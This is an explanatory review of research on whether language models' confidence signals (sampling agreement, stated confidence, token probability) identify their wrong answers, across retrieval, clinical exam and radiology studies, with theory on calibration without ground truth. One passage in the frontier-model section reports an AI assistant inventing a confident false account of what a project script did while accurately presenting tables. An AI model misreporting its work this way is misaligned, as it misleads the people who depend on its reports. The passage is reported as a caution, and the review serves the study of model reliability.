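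### How many errors showed no disagreement

Across the six question sets, 141 of the graph system's 339 errors (42%) showed no disagreement among five samples. With ordinary passage search, the share was 59% of 280 errors. The graph system's share ranged from 8% to 67% across question sets, although the lowest figure is a single error out of 12.

Julka counted an error only if the samples agreed in meaning and their embeddings were also nearly identical. If agreement in meaning alone is required, the shares rise to 52% for the graph system and 67% for the other, so a check based only on semantic entropy could catch at most 48% and 33% of their errors, respectively.

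Drawing more samples helped little. In a test of ordinary passage search on questions that require linking several facts, 68% of the errors still showed no disagreement after 20 samples. The figure for five samples was 79%, but it came from a larger set of questions, so comparing the two does not reliably measure the effect of the extra samples. An answer needs a probability of about 97% to have an even chance of appearing in all 20 samples, so most of the errors that showed no disagreement must have been answers the system would give almost every time.

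These shares are upper bounds on the errors that retrieval caused, because false beliefs, ambiguous questions and marking mistakes can also produce unanimous errors. Julka had a record of the search route for 89 of the 141 errors, and in all 89 the system had retrieved something from the graph. That rules out empty searches in those cases but does not prove that the retrieved material was at fault. In a separate run, wrong answers varied less when the five searches returned more similar material, but the correlations were weak, at −0.23 to −0.30.

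The evidence for empty searches is clearer, but it comes from an artificial setting. When Julka switched off the fallback search and several other features, the graph system got 66 of 200 clinical questions wrong. In 48 of these cases the samples showed no disagreement. The search had found nothing in all 48, so an alert for empty searches would have flagged them. The wrong answers in this test varied less than the right ones, so disagreement had an AUROC of only 0.23 as a predictor of error.

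Stated confidence did far better in the same test, with an AUROC of 0.89 when the model was asked for the probability that each answer was right. This reverses the result for Apple's model, where sampling worked and stated confidence did not. But stated confidence did not work for all retrieval tasks. On questions that required linking facts, with the fallback search switched on, its AUROC was 0.49, compared with 0.69 for disagreement.

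### Accepting only the safest answers

The combined rule that Julka tested accepts an answer only if

- the samples vary less than is typical for that set of questions
- the passages do not, on balance, contradict the answer
- the graph connects the question to the answer with a score of 0.5 or better.

The rule accepted 86 of 1,117 answers (7.7%), and 79 of those were right (91.9%). It accepted only 7 of the 339 errors but withheld 699 of the 778 right answers. Selecting the same number of answers by disagreement alone gave an accuracy of 81.4%, so the other two checks improved accuracy.

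Much of the high accuracy comes from one set of clinical questions, which Julka had also used to tune the graph check. All 48 answers the rule accepted in that set were right, but so were 95% of all answers in the set. A random selection of 48 would have contained no errors about 5% of the time. On the other five sets, the rule accepted 38 of 894 answers, and 82% of those were right, compared with 63% of all answers.

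The rule accepts so few answers partly because its warnings are often false alarms. At least one of the evidence and graph checks flagged 134 of the 141 errors that sampling missed. But on one set of general-knowledge questions, 104 of the 144 answers with weak support in the graph were right, and answers with strong support were wrong slightly more often than those with weak support. The graph check also cannot score answers such as "yes" or "no", which name no entity, so the rule rejected all 100 answers to a set of yes-or-no questions.

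A milder rule keeps more answers but removes fewer errors. Withholding the 20% of answers with the most disagreement cut the error rate from 27% to 18% on those yes-or-no questions, from 31% to 26% on one general-knowledge set, and only from 39.5% to 38.4% on another.

All of these figures come from one small model and small collections of documents, where search is easier. In a separate test, the passage containing the answer was always among the top ten results when there were ten candidates, but only 55% of the time when there were 2,489. Retrieval faults may therefore be more common in real use.

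### Frontier models searching through files

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested one leading model from each of six companies. Each model worked as an agent, using tools to search and read a folder of invented financial documents, and answered each of 41 questions about them three times. One question asks whether a fund may add to an investment. To answer it, the model has to find the fund's current value and the clause in the fund's rules that limits how much it can put into one company.

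When the folder contained only the relevant documents, the models got 83% to 89% of the answers right. When it also contained irrelevant ones, accuracy fell to between 68% and 81%. The models had to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer and could not decline. With the irrelevant documents included, they gave 181 wrong answers, 167 of them with a usable confidence figure. Of those 167, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or above, and only 15 had one below 50.

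Sánchez did not test a confidence check, but the published results show what effect one would have had. The table applies a threshold of 90 to the answers from the full folder and counts answers without a confidence figure as withheld.

| Model | Answers accepted | Accepted answers right | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 118 of 123 | 81% | 22 of 26 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 81 of 122 | 89% | 9 of 27 |
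| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 85 of 123 | 92% | 7 of 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 76 of 123 | 93% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 103 of 123 | 80% | 21 of 40 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 101 of 123 | 78% | 22 of 32 |
| All six | 564 of 737 | 85% | 86 of 181 |

The same threshold stops 27 of Qwen's 32 errors but only 4 of GPT-5.6-sol's 26. The models use the scale differently, and GPT-5.6-sol's confidence averaged 98 within the top band. A threshold above 90 might better separate its correct answers from its errors, but the published bands are too broad to show whether it would.

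For GPT-5.6-sol, running out of search budget was a better warning of a wrong answer than its confidence. Each model had a limited search budget and had to answer immediately when it ran out. GPT-5.6-sol ran out on 25 of its 123 answers and got 14 of those wrong, compared with 12 of the other 98. Reviewing those 25 answers would therefore have caught more than half of its errors. Most of the other models almost never ran out, so this signal was rarely available for them.

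A single confidence figure also covers a whole answer, which may contain both true and false claims. Sánchez describes a case that arose while writing the paper with Fable 5 as an assistant. The model presented accurate tables of results but invented an account of what one of the project's scripts did, in the same assured tone. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and found the error by checking the source files. One case does not show how often this happens, but it led Sánchez to recommend linking each claim to a document that a reader can check. The audit did not test whether this catches more errors.

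### Errors created by the answer key

After the main results were final, Sánchez checked the grading program and found that many of the answers counted as confident errors may not have been errors. The program searched each model's answer for the expected answer and could miss it in another form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million" or a stock-market ticker for a company's legal name. Accepting such equivalents changed 46 verdicts from wrong to right across the two conditions. Two of the 41 questions had expected answers that conflicted with their source documents. Another question's expected answer required a detail that the question didn't ask for, and only three of the six models ever supplied it.

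Under a provisional rescoring, the share of wrong answers that had a confidence of 80 or above fell from 72% to about half. If the rescoring added no new confident errors, it must have removed roughly 70 or more of the original 120, either because the answer was right or because the question was defective.

Mistakes in the answer key are likely to affect the confident errors most. A right answer that the key marks as wrong will usually have the confidence of a right answer, so it looks the same as a calibration-blind error and makes the confidence signal seem worse than it is. Confident "errors" are therefore a good place to look for faults in a key.

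The same grading faults can make different models appear to fail together. Among the questions that at least one of the six models got wrong, the share that at least four got wrong was 47% under the original scoring and 14% after rescoring. Overlapping failures would limit the value of consulting a second model, but part of the apparent overlap here came from the grading.

The revised figures are also uncertain. An automated process did most of the rescoring. Sánchez reviewed 34 of the answers it had changed from wrong to right and found that 4 of the changes were too lenient. Sánchez was also the only human reviewer. However, a substantial number of confident wrong answers remained under every version of the scoring.

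### What each check cost in unanswered questions

The audits used different questions and models, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods. They do show how many answers each check rejected to make the accepted ones more reliable.

| System and check | Answers accepted | Accuracy before and after | Errors stopped | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's model, agreement among five samples | 28% | 43% → 83% | 54 of 59 | 20 of 44 (45%) |
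| Graph retrieval, three checks combined | 7.7% | 70% → 92% | 332 of 339 | 699 of 778 (90%) |
| Six frontier models, stated confidence of 90 or more | 77% | 75% → 85% | 95 of 181 | 78 of 556 (14%) |

The systems started from different levels of accuracy, so the odds of a right answer are a fairer way to compare their gains. These odds rose more than sixfold for Apple's model, from 44 right answers per 59 wrong to 24 per 5. They rose about fivefold with the combined retrieval checks and less than twofold with stated confidence in the frontier models. Stated confidence had by far the lowest overhead of the three, since it needs no extra samples and withheld few right answers, but it let through almost half of the errors.

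The effect of withholding an answer depends on whether a person then reviews it. In an app without human reviewers, users of Apple's model would get no answer to 74 of 103 questions. If a company sent those 74 answers to a reviewer, the reviewer would find errors in about three of every four, which is an efficient use of their time. With the combined retrieval checks, the reviewer would have to check 1,031 of 1,117 answers and would find errors in about one of every three, barely more than in a random sample.

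## Clinical studies with an answer key

Medical examinations contain thousands of questions with official answers, so researchers can use them to test whether a confidence signal would warn a doctor of a wrong answer. A model's stated confidence is usually a weak warning. Token probability and agreement among repeated answers mostly work better, but both miss some errors. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

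### Stated confidence on examination questions

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 655 licensing-examination questions from five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rephrasings of each, for a total of 1,965. The models had to divide 100% of confidence among the four options. Their confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

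The study's abstract gives the confidence gap between right and wrong answers as 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The study's averages for each model imply a slightly wider range, from 0.4 to 5.9 points. In four of the 12 models, confidence was slightly higher on wrong answers.

A gap of 5 points would be useful if confidence hardly varied otherwise, but it varied a lot. GPT-4o averaged 64.4% on right answers and 59.0% on wrong ones, with standard deviations of 16.1 and 14.3 points. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the AUROC would be

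Φ((64.4 − 59.0) / √(16.1² + 14.3²)) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.60

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. By the same calculation, none of the other 11 models does better.

Confidence was also a poor guide to which model to trust. Qwen2-7B answered 46% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 76%, while GPT-4o answered 74% correctly with an average confidence of 63%. Across models and specialties, higher confidence tended to accompany lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.40).

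Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 2,000 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
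| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

These values are fairly low, but a low ECE does not mean that a confidence check would catch many errors. Boie and colleagues write that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one in ten decisions is confidently wrong, but a model that is always right and always states 90% confidence also has an ECE of 0.10.

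Their more useful finding is that calibration differed between specialties. The average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Chance accounts for part of these values. With 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% confidence on each would show an average gap of about 0.024, which is too small to explain 0.141. Boie and colleagues suggest that the correct answers in preventive medicine may be more ambiguous, in which case some of the overconfidence would come from the answer key.

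### Serious errors in explanations for patients

Patients who read their radiology reports online may ask a chatbot to explain them. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, simulated this with 200 reports from a Boston hospital. They generated ten questions about each report, such as where in the body a finding was or how certain the diagnosis was. Three models each answered all 2,000 questions twice, once with the report alone and once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance added, for a total of 12,000 answers. The models also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10.

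Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each answer 3 if it was accurate and comprehensive, 2 if it was ambiguous or incomplete, and 1 if it was inaccurate or contained a clinically significant error. Of the answers that scored 1, 88.4% had a confidence of 8 or more. The abstract reports 131 of these serious errors, but the counts for the three models add up to 146.

| Model | Serious errors | Serious errors with confidence of 8 or more | All answers with confidence of 8 or more (implied) |
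|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 113 | 106 (94%) | about 99% |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 7 (100%) | almost 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 16 (62%) | about 97% |
| All three | 146 | 129 (88%) | about 99% |

Of the serious errors, 88.4% had a confidence of 8 or more, but the last column shows that almost all answers did, so serious errors received high scores somewhat less often than other answers. For Claude, flagging answers below 8 would have sent only 3% or 4% of answers to a reviewer and caught 10 of the 26 serious errors. For the other two models, it would have caught 7 of 120.

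The milder errors are less certain. Radiologists reviewed 1,200 of the answers, and the final panel judged that 102 answers Gemini had marked as ambiguous were accurate. Gemini scored about 9% of all answers below 3. If the sample was typical, it contained roughly 110 such answers, and the panel accepted most of them. Gemini gave full marks to only two answers that the panel considered seriously wrong.

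### Token probability

A model that states 95% confidence in nearly every answer may still compute different probabilities for its right and wrong answers. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared stated confidence with token probability in nine models on 2,522 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each model gave the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the probability of the token for that letter.

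Token probability did better than stated confidence in every model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 0.87 for GPT-4o. The AUROC for stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, with the same two models at the ends. So GPT-4o's output probabilities held useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and its stated confidence reflected only part of it.

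GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. The table shows what a confidence check would have done with each signal at the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Signal | Answers accepted | Accepted answers right | Errors accepted | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1,554 | 95% | 72 of 277 | 763 of 2,245 |
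| Token probability | 1,810 | 98% | 36 of 277 | 471 of 2,245 |

Token probability let through half as many errors while accepting more answers. But 36 errors, or 13%, still had a token probability typical of right answers. The threshold for token probability was so high that it rounds to 100%. The researchers also chose both thresholds on the same questions they used to test them, so a hospital that set its threshold in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

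The difference between the two signals almost disappears in the Brier score, a common measure of overall quality. The score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.10 with stated confidence and 0.09 with token probability. A constant confidence of 89% would score 0.89 × 0.11 ≈ 0.10 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When a model is usually right, a good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that its confidence can identify mistakes.

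The method also depends on the answer being a single letter. In a free-text answer, the model divides probability among different wordings as well as different medical claims. Perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, did worse than the letter's probability in all nine models. Language mattered too, and on questions from mainland China, token probability had an AUROC of only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini.

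### Agreement among repeated answers

In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues tested semantic entropy on free-text answers to questions from the membership examinations of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. They started with 1,824 questions and removed those that needed an image or table or did not suit short answers, leaving 1,670. GPT-4o answered each question ten times. Semantic entropy, which is low when the answers share one meaning, had an AUROC of 0.76 for separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.62 for perplexity.

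Specialists also judged the answers to 105 of the questions. On this subset, semantic entropy reached 0.97, with a 95% interval of 0.91 to 1.00, while perplexity fell to 0.57. Chance alone is unlikely to explain semantic entropy's rise from 0.76, which is far outside the interval.

Mistakes in marking the full set could explain some of it. Suppose a share a of the answers marked right are really wrong, a share b of those marked wrong are really right, and these mistakes are unrelated to entropy. The measured AUROC is then

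0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

For a true value of 0.97 to appear as 0.76, a and b must add up to about 0.45, as they would if, for example, 5% of the answers marked right were wrong and 40% of those marked wrong were right. The same mistakes would also have lowered the figure for perplexity. Correcting for them would raise it from 0.62 to about 0.72, but on the subset it was 0.57, with an interval whose upper end is 0.68. Faulty marking alone therefore does not fit both results.

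A difference in clustering fits the results better. The step that groups answers by meaning succeeded on only 30% of the questions. If it worked better on the 105 that specialists checked, semantic entropy would perform better on them and perplexity would not. The errors in this subset may also have varied more. Both explanations are conjectures. Until a larger sample marked by specialists confirms the 0.97, the 0.76 is the safer estimate.

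Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats, such as an outdated dose given in all ten answers. It could also miss errors if clustering groups together answers that differ in one important detail, such as whether a drug is safe before or after the twelfth week of pregnancy.

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions and also found that semantic entropy was the strongest signal overall. They grouped the ten samples by the option each one chose, which avoids the clustering problem. Good discrimination did not imply good calibration, since Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, had the highest AUROC of those they compared closely but was among the worst calibrated. All ten models answered only 27% to 35% of the speech and language pathology questions correctly, little better than guessing, although several exceeded 90% on clinical psychology.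 Such uniformly low scores could mean that the questions are very hard, but the answer key is also worth checking.

The best signal can differ from model to model. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases with images and drew 20 answers to each. They also tested a combined score, which multiplies the share of samples in which an answer appears by its average stated confidence. An answer that appears in 12 of 20 samples with an average confidence of 80% scores 0.6 × 80 = 48. The table gives AUROCs.

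| Model | Stated confidence, first answer | Agreement among 20 answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Gemini's stated confidence was close to useless, but agreement among its answers worked fairly well. For Claude, asking once for its confidence did at least as well as sampling 20 answers. With only 94 cases, the intervals are about 0.2 wide, so most differences within a row could be due to chance, though the gap for Gemini is the clearest.

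### Setting a threshold that holds

A hospital cannot tell from any of these AUROCs how many answers it can safely accept without review. To promise an error rate below 5%, it needs a threshold that has passed a test on enough questions with known answers. Even if every accepted answer in the test is right, the hospital needs 59 of them to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If it tries 100 thresholds and corrects for the greater chance that one passes by luck, it needs 149.

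*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) applied a test of this kind to questions about medical images. It tested nine confidence signals on five open models with average accuracies of 39% to 61% on three question sets. No signal could guarantee an error rate below 5% on any set. At a tolerance of 20%, the best threshold for all five models together accepted 11.5% of the answers on one set and none on another. Results for single models were better. On the first set, about half of the answers from each of the three most accurate models could be accepted at that tolerance.

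A fixed threshold of 80% confidence was unreliable. In 12 of the 28 combinations where it accepted any answers, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, also did not predict how many answers could be accepted with a guarantee that at most 20% were wrong. On one question set, two signals had nearly identical AUROCs of 0.627 and 0.625, but the guarantee covered only 2.1% of answers with the first signal and 7.1% with the second. The guarantee depends on the few answers with the highest confidence, while AUROC averages over all answers.

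Using local data raised the share of answers that Khanmohammadi and colleagues could accept at the 20% tolerance from 6.8% to 37.6%. They trained a new probe on 500 labelled questions from the first set and used another 500 to set its threshold. A hospital would need specialists to label such questions.

### Missing information

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models become less certain when they may lack an important detail, as a doctor should. They used 500 questions from the same Indian collection as Boie and colleagues. In the first part, they added warnings of increasing strength, from a note that some clinical details might be incomplete to a statement that the information might be insufficient to make a diagnosis with certainty. In the second part, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine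 the correct answer".

| Model | Accuracy, no warning → strongest | Confidence, no warning → strongest | Abstained when the correct option was gone | Confidently chose a wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% → 80% | 91% → 90% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% → 68% | 90% → 86% | 37% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% → 50% | 99% → 97% | 24% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 83% → 84% | 81% → 80% | 19% | 19% |
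| Llama 3 8B | 75% → 75% | 91% → 90% | 16% | 83% |

The warnings barely changed accuracy or confidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the questions kept all their clinical details and were as easy to answer as before, so a calibrated model should have kept its confidence the same. GPT-5's confidence was already slightly below its accuracy, so lowering it would have made the model less well calibrated. The result is more worrying for Mistral, which was right half the time and stated at least 97% confidence with or without a warning.

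Removing the correct option had a larger effect. GPT-4o abstained most often, but on fewer than 40% of questions. GPT-5 abstained on only 19%, yet it made far fewer confident errors than GPT-4o. Its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, and only about a quarter of its wrong choices had a confidence above 80%, compared with more than two-thirds for GPT-4o. Rejecting answers with a confidence of 80% or lower would therefore have stopped most of GPT-5's errors, even though it seldom abstained. The paper reports that Llama chose a wrong option on 79.8% of questions and did so confidently on 82.8%, but these figures cannot both be correct.

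The abstention rates are hard to interpret because the new option is not quite true. Suppose a question describes a clear case of appendicitis, but "appendicitis" is no longer among the choices. A model that identifies the disease must choose between a wrong diagnosis and a false statement that the information is insufficient. An option such as "none of these" would have made the test fairer.

The experiment by Khanmohammadi and colleagues comes closer to removing clinical information. Replacing the medical image with a blank one eliminated 61% of the models' correct answers, so the models did use the images. The researchers then substituted unrelated photographs. If an answer stayed the same, that suggests the image had played no part in it. A good confidence signal should be lower for such answers, but on the largest question set only P(True) was lower. The trained probes gave these answers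 no lower confidence, even after training on medical questions.

Extra information can also mislead a model. When Shin and colleagues added personal details to the radiology reports, the odds of an inadequate answer rose by about 11%, though the lower end of the interval was no change. One report, on an 87-year-old who had fallen, read "no relevant change". Once a model was given the patient's age, it described a rib fracture that was not in the report.

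### Physicians' own confidence

Doctors can also be confidently wrong. Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 physicians to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder, and to rate their confidence, according to Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013). The physicians got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Study: Physician Confidence Not Linked to Diagnostic Accuracy*. Their average confidence fell much less, from 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases to 6.4 on the harder ones.

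The more confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests. CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, an article from a malpractice insurer, reports that most did not seek more tests or consultations for the harder cases. A physician who investigates further only when in doubt is using her confidence to check her judgement, and this check would have missed many of the errors. However, two cases that almost everyone gets wrong are not typical of medical practice. They probably resemble a more common disease, which would give false confidence to any doctor who recognised the usual pattern.

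Other studies found a similar pattern with less extreme cases. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, accuracy fell from 70% on the easiest of seven cases to 35% on the hardest, while average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with internal medicine residents, differences in average confidence explained only 3% of the variation in accuracy between residents, so the more confident residents were not much more accurate. This comparison does not measure whether each resident was more confident on the cases he or she got right.

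The residents had some sense of their mistakes. They found the cases they diagnosed correctly less complex and put less effort into them. But they wished to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. Used to predict errors, the wish for help would have an AUROC of about 0.55 (0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates).

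Shin and colleagues say that human clinicians, unlike language models, usually express doubt about complex cases. These studies give that contrast limited support. They also do not show that doctors' confidence is worse than models', because the doctors and the models answered different questions. Han and colleagues compared human and model accuracy on the same cases, but had no confidence ratings from the humans. In the median case, 59% of the human answers were correct.

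### What examination questions leave out

The writer of an exam question has already chosen the relevant findings and made sure that one option is correct. In practice, someone has to decide what to tell the model. If a patient describes chest pain but does not mention a swollen calf, which can be a sign of a blood clot, the model may give an answer that is reasonable given the description but wrong for the patient. Repeated sampling would not reveal the missing symptom, just as it did not reveal the faulty documents in Julka's experiment.

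Unlike an exam answer, which can be marked at once, a diagnosis may take months to prove wrong, and some patients never return. Doctors also order fewer tests when they are confident, so the errors that come to light are not a random sample. Suppose a clinic makes 1,000 confident diagnoses, of which 100 are wrong, and 200 uncertain ones, of which 80 are wrong. It follows up 10% of the confident diagnoses and 80% of the uncertain ones, and each follow-up reveals any error.

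| | Diagnoses | Actual errors | Errors discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Uncertain | 200 | 80 | 64 |

Confident diagnoses account for 56% of the actual errors but only 14% of those discovered. If a team measured calibration from the clinic's records and counted every diagnosis without a known error as correct, it would conclude that confident diagnoses are 99% accurate when the true figure is 90%. To avoid this mistake, the clinic would have to follow up a random sample of confident diagnoses as well.

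Specialists also sometimes disagree about the correct answer. In the radiology study, the specialists' scores for 65 contested answers agreed only slightly better than chance, with a coefficient of 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. After they read Gemini's reasons for its own scores, the coefficient rose to 0.85. In some cases the reasons described an error that the radiologists had overlooked. But people who read the same argument may also agree because it persuaded them, whether or not it was right, and the study used the radiologists' final agreement as the ground truth.

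## Theory: calibration when no answer can be checked

A decision such as whether to operate on a frail patient usually has no answer key against which to measure calibration. Researchers have proposed substitutes, including a panel's opinion, the patient's later view and tests of a judge's consistency. Each works only under particular assumptions.

### Why honest scoring needs an outcome

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster does best by reporting her true probability. The Brier score is one example. A forecaster who reports probability c pays a penalty of (1 − c)² if the event happens and c² if it does not. If she believes the probability is q, she expects to pay

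q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when c = q. With a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, and a report of 90% has one of 0.25.

Calculating the penalty requires knowing whether the event happened. If an organiser uses a panel's verdict instead, the same algebra applies, but q becomes the probability that the panel will say the event happened. A doctor who is 90% sure that a treatment is right, but sees only a 30% chance that the panel will favour it, then minimises the expected penalty by reporting 30%.

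Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only some chance that an outcome will be checked, because that chance multiplies all the expected penalties equally. Someone who can afford to repeat only one scientific study in ten can therefore still collect honest forecasts about all ten. This helps when checking every answer would be too expensive, but not when the answers cannot be checked at all.

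### Three ways for the truth to be missing

A question can lack an answer key because nobody observed the truth, because the right answer depends on what the patient values, or because no right answer exists. "Wrong" and "90% confident" mean something different in each case.

| | Example | What "wrong" means | What "90% confident" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved truth | Did an infection kill a patient who had no autopsy? | The answer does not match what happened | Nine in ten such answers are true, though nobody can count them |
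| Truth relative to the patient's values | Should this patient have the operation? | The choice does not serve what this patient cares about | The choice suits nine in ten patients who fit the description |
| No truth | Which of two patients should get the last intensive-care bed? | Disputed | Disputed |

Many unobserved truths concern what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Lehmann's examples include the effects of a policy, since decision-makers rarely learn what the alternative would have done. Similarly, a doctor who treats a patient never sees what would have happened to that patient without treatment. There is a fact about whether confidence on such questions is calibrated, but nobody can measure it directly.

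When the answer depends on the patient's values, a model can be uncertain even if it knows all the medicine. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, make a parallel distinction between not knowing an answer and not knowing what the question means. Someone who asks where "the new Fallout game" is set might mean any of several games. They write the probability of an answer a to a question q as a sum over its possible meanings d:

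P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) × P(d | q)

If d instead stands for the patient's possible values, the formula gives the probability that a recommendation is right for a patient whose values are unknown. A hospital could test that probability by carefully asking patients what matters to them.

Cole and colleagues found that a language model's answer probabilities gave some indication of whether it knew a fact, but not of whether the question was ambiguous. Their best method for recognising ambiguous questions was right 58% of the time on a set in which 53% of the questions were ambiguous. Models may be equally poor at noticing that a medical answer depends on unstated values, but the experiment did not test this.

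### Confidence in a moral judgement

Knowing each patient's chances and wishes does not settle who should get the last hospital bed. If one patient is more likely to survive and the other has waited longer, two doctors can still disagree about which matters more.

A moral realist holds that one of the doctors may be mistaken, because there is a fact about who should get the bed. On this view, 90% confidence is a degree of belief in a moral claim, and it is calibrated if nine in ten such claims are true. Critics can object that nobody could ever find out which claims are true. The realist can reply that a fact can exist even if nobody can check it, as with the patient who had no autopsy. But an autopsy was possible, and people agree on what it would have shown, whereas they do not agree on a procedure for settling moral disputes. Realists can offer arguments and considered judgements as evidence,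 but they have no agreed set of correct answers to check confidence against.

Anti-realists deny that there is such a fact, and their reasons affect what they can say about confidence. Error theorists think that people use moral claims to state moral facts, but that no such facts exist. If they are right, no claim that a patient ought to get the bed is true, so the only calibrated confidence in such a claim is zero. Expressivists think that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as approval, instead of describing a fact. They can still call a judgement mistaken if the person would give it up after learning more and thinking harder. Confidence of 90% could then mean a 90% chance that the person would still hold the judgement afterwards, which researchers could partly test by giving people more information and time.

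The expressivist proposal makes moral confidence measurable, but a dogmatist who never changes his mind could state 100% confidence in everything and be perfectly calibrated. The expressivist can answer that refusing to reconsider is not thinking harder, but then needs a standard for good thinking that the dogmatist might also reject. Expressivists also have to separate confidence from importance, and the strength of a single attitude does not obviously capture both. A person can be unsure whether eating meat is wrong and still believe that, if it is wrong, it is very wrong.

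### The treatment threshold

Many medical decisions combine a factual question with one about values. In the 1970s Pauker and Kassirer derived a formula that separates the two, for a doctor who must decide whether to treat without further tests. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and C the harm of treating someone who does not. The expected gain from treatment is pB − (1 − p)C, so the doctor should treat if

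p > C / (B + C)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) extends the formula to patients who weigh harms and benefits differently. For example, suppose a drug causes a serious bleed in 2 of every 100 people who take it. Without the drug, 25 of every 100 people with the disease would have a dangerous clot, and the drug would prevent 20 of these clots.

Maria and David each have a 20% risk of the disease. Maria thinks a bleed is exactly as bad as a clot, so for her, treating 100 ill people has a net benefit of 20 − 2 = 18 and treating 100 healthy people does harm of 2. The ratio of B to C is therefore 9 to 1. David thinks a bleed is three times as bad, so for him the benefit is 20 − 6 = 14, the harm is 6, and the ratio is 7 to 3.

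| | B | C | Threshold | Expected gain at 20% risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 9 | 1 | 10% | 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = +1 | Treat |
| David | 7 | 3 | 30% | 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 3 = −1 | Do not treat |

Maria and David agree on every medical fact, yet the right decision is different for each.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk and recommends treatment to all of them with 90% confidence. Twenty of them have the disease, so the risk estimate is calibrated. If 60 patients share Maria's values and 40 share David's, the recommendation is right for only 60, and 90% confidence is too high. Knowing which patients have the disease would not reveal this error. At a clinic where 90 of 100 patients share Maria's values, the same 90% confidence would be calibrated.

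A model can avoid the problem by reporting the risk and leaving the weighing to the patient. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) rearrange the formula for this purpose in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*. At a risk of p, treatment is worthwhile if failing to treat an ill patient is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as treating a healthy one. At 20% the ratio is 4, so the doctor can ask whether a missed case would be at least four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Maria would say yes and David would say no, and neither has to put an exact number on every harm and benefit.

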